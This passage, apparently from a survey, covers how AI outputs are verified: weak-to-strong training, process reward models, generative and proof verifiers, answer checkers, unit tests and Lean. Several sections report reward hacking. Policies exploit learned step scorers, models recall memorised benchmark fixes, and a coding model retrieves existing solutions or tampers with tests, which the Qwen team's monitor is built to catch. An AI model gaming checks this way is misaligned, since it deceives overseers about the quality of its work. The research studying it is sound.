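Another approach is to accept that the labels contain mistakes and hope that a model trained on them becomes more accurate than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) tested this by training strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. The weak model stands in for a human rater, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than its raters. Unlike the main experiments on critics and debate, this study tests the labels directly as a training signal.

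A student model can outdo its teacher because it also draws on what it learned before seeing the teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the rule "is this true?" may fit the labels better than any other simple rule. A strong model that already represents truth in some form could learn that rule and answer nearly all the statements correctly, disagreeing with its teacher on the 200 mistakes. But if all 200 mistakes are popular misconceptions, the rule "would most people believe this?" fits the labels perfectly, and a student that learns it will repeat every mistake. A teacher's preference for sycophantic or confident answers also produces consistent errors, which makes it more dangerous than occasional carelessness.

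*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) puts mathematical limits on what the student can achieve. For classification tasks, it shows that the weak teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train for too long, because it would start to copy the teacher's mistakes. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making mistakes of its own.

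### Recognising a flaw once somebody points it out

Critics and debate depend on flaws being easier to recognise than to find, as many bugs are. A contractor might never think of the input that breaks a program, but can run the program on it once a critic names it. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the quotation checker helped judges who hadn't read the story see that a quotation was genuine.

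The condition may hold less well as questions get harder. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a sycophantic reply next to one that corrected the user's misconception and explained the mistake. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

Weak-to-strong training doesn't require anyone to point out flaws, but developers face the same problem when they check the result. In an experiment, an answer key shows whether the student or the teacher is right when they disagree. Without a key, people have to recognise the teacher's mistake when they see the student's answer. If they can't, a student that has surpassed its teacher will look the same to them as one that has learned something false.

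## How is a verifier trained to grade solutions and their steps?

School maths problems come with answer keys, so developers can train a verifier on solutions marked right or wrong instead of on people's preferences. A verifier trained this way can be very good at picking out a right answer from many attempts. It can also accept bad reasoning, because the key covers only the final answer. Labelling each step of a solution and having the verifier write out its checks both help with this. The evidence for using step scores to choose between finished solutions is much stronger than the evidence for using them as a reward in training.

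### Learning from the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the basic method. They also created GSM8K, the set of school maths problems used in several of the experiments above, with about 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a language model, the generator, on written solutions for two epochs (passes through the training set).
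2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. Mark each solution right if its final answer matches the key, and wrong if it doesn't.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict these marks.
5. For a new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

The generator's training was kept short because, with more epochs, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 attempts at a problem became too alike, and the chance that at least one was right fell.

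The verifier makes a prediction after every token of a solution. If $v_t$ is its prediction after token $t$, and $y$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, training reduces

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - y)^2$$

over the $T$ tokens. This is the same penalty as in the Brier score, so the verifier does best by predicting the true chance of success. If 70% of the solutions that begin a certain way end with the right answer, the best prediction at that point is 0.7. Verifiers that made only one prediction, at the end, learned faster but soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting throughout pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answers.

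With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the verifier thus helped about as much as making the model 30 times as large. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

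Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers probably didn't check solutions very thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to the researchers that the verifier often relied on rough cues. Accuracy also fell when the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from more than 400 solutions, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored too highly.

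### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer, 1/4, is correct, so if solutions are labeled by their final answers, this one goes into the training data as correct. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A verifier trained on these labels may learn to give the method a high score whenever it happens to work.

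When solutions are marked only by their final answers, a verifier gets no credit for spotting faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, the verifier gave a low score to such a solution, and this counted as a mistake because the final number matched the answer key.

Outcome labels also don't show where a solution goes wrong. A ten-step solution with an error only in its last step gets the same label as one that goes wrong in its first. On hard problems, most of a model's solutions contain an error, so another "wrong" label adds little information.

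### Marking every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the individual steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading, and they generally stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but didn't have a model solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one method. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

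To get more out of each label, the researchers mostly had people label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen this way were as useful as 2.6 times as many labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The process reward model gives each step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct, and the score for a solution with $K$ steps is the product

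$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i$$

If ten steps each have a probability of 0.98, the solution scores 0.82. If one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities slightly favors shorter solutions, but using the lowest step score instead made little difference to the results.

The process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of them. It clearly beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The researchers then used questions from exams released after they had compiled GPT-4's training text, with 100 solutions to each:

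| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. It did better overall only because of the competition problems. The samples are small, so a gap of a few points on a single exam could be due to chance.

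The two reward models had also been trained on different solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. To isolate it, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave the best results. With only one label per solution, the small models did noticeably better when the labels came from the large model than when they came from the answer key. The large model can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, whereas checking against the answer key would accept it. So outcome labels seem to do worse both because they credit bad reasoning and because they don't locate errors.

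An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and outcome labels worked about equally well on school maths. Lightman and colleagues think the results were similar because that study used far fewer step labels than their own.

The process reward model still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The model accepted a solution that counted five ways out of 30 for the bags to end up with the same contents. There are ten, because Bob's bag contains two balls of the colour Alice moved when he picks one.

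### Step labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, and harder maths needs labellers with more training. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a test of whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step. The researchers cut a solution off after the step, had a model finish it eight times, and compared the eight final answers with the correct answer.

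Suppose six of the eight continuations from step 3 reach the right answer, but none of the eight from step 4 do. Step 4 has probably ruined the solution, so the method places the error there. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, which is 0.75 for step 3 and 0 for step 4. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so step 3 gets 1 and step 4 gets 0. The researchers trained their process reward model on hard labels.

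A wrong step can get a good label if a model continuing from it corrects the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it out. If each of the eight continuations has a 10% chance of recovering this way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and one is enough to give the wrong step a good hard label.

The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is correct but the model can finish the problem only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the correct step gets a label of 0. Soft labels don't solve this problem, because the average share of successes can be 10% either because the step was wrong or because the rest of the problem was hard.

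The researchers checked 160 steps from school maths solutions by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate. As the arithmetic above would predict, more continuations made them less accurate, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added, but verifiers trained on them were no better than those trained on hard labels.

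These imperfect labels still produced a useful verifier. When it chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 44.5% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. With a stronger generator, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, its lead over both was less than 2 points.

*Math-Shepherd* also tested step scores from its process reward model as a reward in reinforcement learning. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome reward model. But the process reward model was slightly worse than a majority vote at choosing among the trained model's solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). The researchers think the reward model wasn't good enough to supervise the stronger model, which fits the earlier finding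 that a fixed verifier catches fewer mistakes from stronger models.

Writing continuations takes a lot of computation. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids this by training a verifier on final answers, then tracking the verifier's confidence after each step that the solution will reach the right answer. If that confidence falls from 0.8 after step 2 to 0.3 after step 3, the method labels step 3 as wrong. It doesn't need an answer key for the new solutions, but its labels can only be as accurate as the verifier's confidence.

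### The case against scoring steps

DeepSeek, some of whose researchers worked on Math-Shepherd, later decided against process reward models. Its 2025 paper on R1 gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Determining whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and people can't label enough steps. The policy also learns to exploit a learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did consider process reward models good at ranking finished answers.

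Other evidence supports the second and third reasons. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. To screen labellers, Lightman and colleagues required only 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on 30 test questions. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training a policy against a process reward model raised its scores, but 43% of the gain disappeared when its responses were rephrased, so a large part of the reward was apparently for wording. Some policies trained this way have got much worse at maths while their scores rose.

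The trouble may be with learned step scorers more than with rewarding steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school maths. Instead of a learned scorer, they used a program that compared each calculation with the steps of a reference solution, and the reward was the share that matched. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

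However, its reasoning was worse. On a sample of 45 questions, solutions from the model rewarded for its steps scored 0.22 for logical validity, compared with 0.40 for the model rewarded for its answers and 0.56 for the untrained model. Its solutions were also much longer and often contradicted themselves. A solution can be logically unsound even if each calculation in it is correct. The result comes from one small model and a small sample, so it may not hold for larger models or samples.

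### Verifiers that write out their checks

The verifiers described so far produce a score directly, without writing out any reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write out a check of the solution before giving a score. In their conference slides, they hypothesized that language models "need tokens to think, even for verification".

The verifier reads a question and a solution, goes through the solution step by step, and then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability that it gives to "Yes". Because a written check can contain mistakes too, the researchers sample $K$ checks, usually 32, and average the probabilities:

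$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question, solution, check}_i)$$

This resembles P(True), the self-assessment that Kadavath and colleagues studied, except that this model has been trained in checking and it writes out its reasoning first.

In one problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each but come with a 20% discount as a bundle. One solution missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle and scored the solution 0.0015.

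Zhang and colleagues needed examples of good checks to train the verifier to write its own. They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, a correct reference solution to use while checking each solution, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone isn't enough, because a check with worthless reasoning still reaches the right verdict by chance half the time. They didn't give the verifier the reference solutions, since it wouldn't have them for new problems.

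A verifier built on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, then chose among solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 93.4%. That doesn't mean that written checks produced a 20-point gain, because an ordinary verifier also helps a lot. The researchers compared the two kinds on four sets of maths questions, after training both only on school maths:

| Questions | One solution | Ordinary verifier | Generative verifier |
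|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

On every set, most of the improvement came from having a trained verifier at all. Writing out the checks added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder questions.

Written checks also take more computation. On MATH, the generative verifier matched the ordinary verifier's accuracy with about five solutions instead of 32. But at 32 checks per solution, it would have to write about 160 checks, while the ordinary verifier only reads 32 solutions. Fewer checks may be enough, since even one per solution beat the ordinary verifier on college maths.

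### Verifying proofs

None of these methods can grade a proof, because a proof usually has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Lean can check a formal proof, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a verifier for such proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and then give it a score $s'$. Its reward depended on how close this was to the mathematicians' score $s$:

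$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward doesn't depend on whether the flaws the verifier reports are real. If a proof fails because it divides by zero in its third line, a verifier that misses this and objects to a correct fifth line still earns the full reward for giving the proof a score of 0.

To close this gap, mathematicians also rated the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the flaws described in the critique exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the critique of the fifth line would get no reward.

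The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise may reflect critiques that suit the meta-verifier without being more truthful. Ratings by mathematicians before and after this training would have been stronger evidence.

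### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a proof-writing model. At first, this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, and gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. If the self-assessment earns full marks whenever its score matches the verifier's, the rewards are:

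| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't fix a flaw in its proof gets more reward for admitting it, as long as the verifier is likely to notice. Suppose the verifier accepts the flawed proof with probability $q$. Claiming that the proof is correct earns an average reward of $q$, while admitting the flaw earns $0.24 + 0.52q$, which is higher when $q$ is below one half. So as the model's mistakes become harder to spot, the verifier has to improve to preserve the incentive to be honest.

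The verifier also needs new labelled proofs to learn from, and the researchers eventually automated the labelling. The verifier writes many critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks several times whether each reported flaw is real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process fully replaced human labelling. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figures.

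On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. This rule works only if the verifier rarely reports flaws that don't exist. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. At 1%, it would pass 53% of the time. DeepSeek therefore has a practical reason to care about false objections, even when they don't change the accuracy of the scores.

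Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are better evidence than the paper's comparisons with other companies' models on easier problems, which DeepSeek's own verifier graded.

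### Later proof verifiers

Several teams have since built on this work. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a proof verifier using a meta-verifier's rating as the reward. A proof must pass all eight of the verifier's checks to be accepted. The verifier scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Aletheia has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

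Automatic proof grades can still be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a set of hard olympiad-style problems, with 64 grading attempts. The mean score was 73.8, 11.9 points above the human experts' rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7, 4.2 points below that rating. The researchers could tell which rule was closer only because people had already graded the proofs.

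*LeanPRM* (2026) returns to grading individual steps. It trains the verifier on proofs written in ordinary language, but bases the grades on Lean, a formal proof checker.

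## When can a program do the grading, and how often is it wrong?

A program can replace a trained verifier when somebody can state in advance what a right answer has to match. A sum can have an answer key, code can have tests, and a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language. Programs take little compute and grade consistently, but they often make mistakes. When answer checkers are wrong, it is mostly because they reject right answers, while unit tests can both reject right code and accept wrong code. Proof checkers are very reliable at judging whether a proof is valid, but they can't check whether the theorem is the one that people meant.

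### Why programs replaced reward models for maths and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 made it popular. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now depend on it. A reward model needs thousands of human comparisons, and a policy can raise its score by writing longer or more confident answers. A program that compares a final number with a key needs no annotators, and the prose around the number doesn't affect the score. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek computed R1's reward with rules to prevent reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite another survey that claims RLVR has effectively eliminated reward hacking, because a policy can't game a compiler.

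R1's training used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ for the same question, as in the 17 × 24 example, and then divides the difference by the standard deviation $s$ of those rewards. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Suppose three of eight answers are right, but the program rejects one of the three because it ends in a full stop. The average reward is 0.25, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of 1.73. The rejected right answer gets −0.58, the same as the five wrong ones, so training makes it less likely too. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

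### Answer checkers

An answer checker finds the final answer in a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. It may compare them as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. "1/2" and "0.5" are different as text but equal as numbers, so the grade can depend on which comparison the programmer chose.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rule-based checkers for maths problems were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, where answers are more often words, the checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. That share depends partly on how often the model answers correctly. A checker that rejects 10% of right answers would produce about the same figure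 if the model was right 86% of the time.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these mistakes without needing anyone to mark answers. Xin took 4,990 answers from answer keys and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection is then certainly a mistake. The four checker configurations gave these results:

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
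|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, from DeepSeek's maths models | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | No verdict, because it couldn't read the answer |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation |

The last two checkers are the same widely used program with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the default setting, which reads LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics), spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, which should be easy to fix. The choice of checker and settings could change a model's maths score a lot, so a developer who reports the score should name both.

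The range depends partly on how the test was designed. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle, so the four weren't scored on exactly the same answers. About two fifths of the answers were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places. Real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the figures aren't estimates of how many right answers a checker rejects in training.

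The audit also found a false positive. The second checker in the table accepts a number if it differs from the key by no more than one part in 10,000. This allows for rounding, but it also allows 10,001 when the key is 10,000, which is wrong if the question asks how many ways a group of guests can be seated. Whenever the checker returned a verdict on an answer that was off by one, it rejected the answer if the key was below 10,000 and accepted it if the key was 10,000 or more.

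A language model given the answer key grades answers in words much more accurately than a set of rules does. Yan and colleagues tested math-verify, a rule-based checker, on 2,000 answers, half of them right. It scored 83.6% on numbers, 72.0% on algebraic expressions, 19.4% on multiple-choice answers and 8.6% on text. A checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so the lowest figures presumably include many cases where math-verify gave no usable verdict. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 92.9% on the same set.

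Replacing the rules with a model can lead to more grading errors. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from one set of maths problems, on which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Rules are probably the better choice where answers are numbers, provided they handle full stops correctly.

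Neither kind of checker can correct a mistake in the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about turning English into database queries.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A wrong program can pass if the tests cover only part of the task. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list of numbers, and every test uses a list of odd length. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry will pass, but it will be wrong for most lists of even length.

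More tests catch more wrong programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers increased the number of tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and models' scores fell by as much as 28.9%. Faults in the new tests may explain some of that drop. On a similar set called MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but researchers who examined these programs found that only about half were wrong.

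Test suites for real software projects have gaps too. In another study, an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass may be much lower, because the attacker was deliberately looking for gaps. This difference matters less in reinforcement learning, because training is also a kind of search for whatever passes.

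OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite mistake. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that experts picked in 2024 because their tests seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of them, those that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description:

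- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A repair that does the same job under another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something that the description left out. One description covers a single fault in a function, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original programmers fixed at the same time.
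- The other 5.1% had various faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could fairly pass any of them, and the other problems were all sound, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the project being repaired, had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed its own models and those of two other companies, and found that each could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. A model that remembers the official repair can therefore pass an overly strict test that a different but good repair would fail.

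OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

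In eight months, the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that are too lenient, but the reviewers chose leniency as the main fault in only 4.1% to 9.4% of all tasks, depending on the review. The model may also have guessed what an unclear task required, or memorized the answer.

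These audits don't show that unit tests rarely accept wrong programs. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, where it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find ones that were too lenient. Whether tests tend to reject correct programs or accept wrong ones probably depends on who wrote them and why. OpenAI points out that programmers in a real project write tests to confirm one particular change, so they have no reason to allow for other solutions. Adding tests can also make grading worse. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair.

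### Proof checkers

Lean checks every step of a proof. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing some tests, because a proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which a person or a model has to translate from the original question.

The translation can go wrong in small ways. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This makes the statement "(a − b) + b = a" false for natural numbers, because with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 3. The statement has no correct proof, so a model training on it would get no reward, however good its algebra was. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is easy to prove because there are no such primes. If a theorem's assumptions contain a hidden contradiction like this one, Lean will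 accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest.

Gupta and Joshi summarise an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings of this and other kinds, 398 of them proven mechanically. Using a model for the translation adds more mistakes. One system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then proves them has a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

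### What a formal check added to 722 manuscripts

Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts had a Lean proof, so results with and without a formal check can be compared. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level written proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

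Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. With so many attempts, even a good informal check would let through many mistakes. Suppose the model wrote sound proofs for 400 of the problems and plausible but wrong ones for the other 3,600. A check that accepts 90% of sound proofs and only 2% of wrong ones would pass 360 sound proofs and 72 wrong ones, so one in six published proofs would be wrong. A formal check brings the 2% close to zero, as long as the formal statements accurately express the original problems.

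Those figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real ones. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, and worries mainly about the ones without Lean proofs.

Lean would have rejected the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts if the argument had been written in formal form. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified.

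OpenAI has done this more carefully on a smaller scale. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a Lean proof of every result. Formalising a result needn't take longer than finding it. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the model took about 88 hours to develop its solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint.

Mathematicians still have to judge whether a result proved in Lean is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains. A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper published beside it is correct. In the Navier–Stokes case the two didn't match, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

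### Why a fixed check may stop working

The checks described so far had fixable faults. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that no check for coding agents will last, however much it is fixed.

The team wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful and robust. It is scalable if it is practical to run on as many answers as training requires. It is faithful if its verdict reflects what the user wanted, not a narrower substitute. It is robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual or adversarial answers, including those from a policy that is getting better at earning the reward.

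Existing graders usually manage two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they test only a small part of what people want from software. Language-model judges are scalable and can capture more of the user's intent, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them to grade millions of answers.

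The team argues against a fixed reward because users can't fully describe what they want. A customer who asks for a booking form may not think to mention that it shouldn't accept past dates until they see one that does. Any test suite or list of criteria therefore only approximates the user's intent. Training rewards whatever passes, which includes both better work and work that exploits the difference between the test and the intent. A stronger policy either finds more of these exploits or passes everything, in which case all its answers get the same reward and it stops learning. The team concludes that in both cases developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves.

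The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, so the theorem adds less than it seems to. The point about intent is stronger, but it applies only where the check leaves something out. The check for a Sudoku grid leaves nothing out, so no policy, however strong, will find a wrong grid that passes. Once a policy solves every puzzle, it needs harder puzzles to keep learning, but the checker can stay the same. Most software is much more like the booking form, where the check does leave something out.

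### An experiment with software repairs

The Qwen team tested two remedies on tasks made from real changes to software projects. The first used a language-model agent to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Some instructions relied on private Slack conversations, and some tests expected the original programmers' spelling mistakes. Judging whether the tests matched was harder than judging whether the instructions were clear. In its best configuration, the agent recognised 87% of the well-matched tasks, and 76% of the tasks it called well matched really were. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

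Tasks the model never solved contained many more of these faults than tasks it usually solved. A developer who sees a model fail a task every time might conclude that the task is hard when the tests are actually wrong.

The second remedy was a monitor for cheating. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, the model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because the model tampered mainly when it was stuck.

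The monitor reads the record of an attempt, including the commands, the files opened and any network use, and lowers the reward if it finds a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks through new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor doesn't know yet, and the team adds them. The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor. A "clean" solution passes the tests without setting off the monitor, and a "hacked" one passes but sets it off:

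| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
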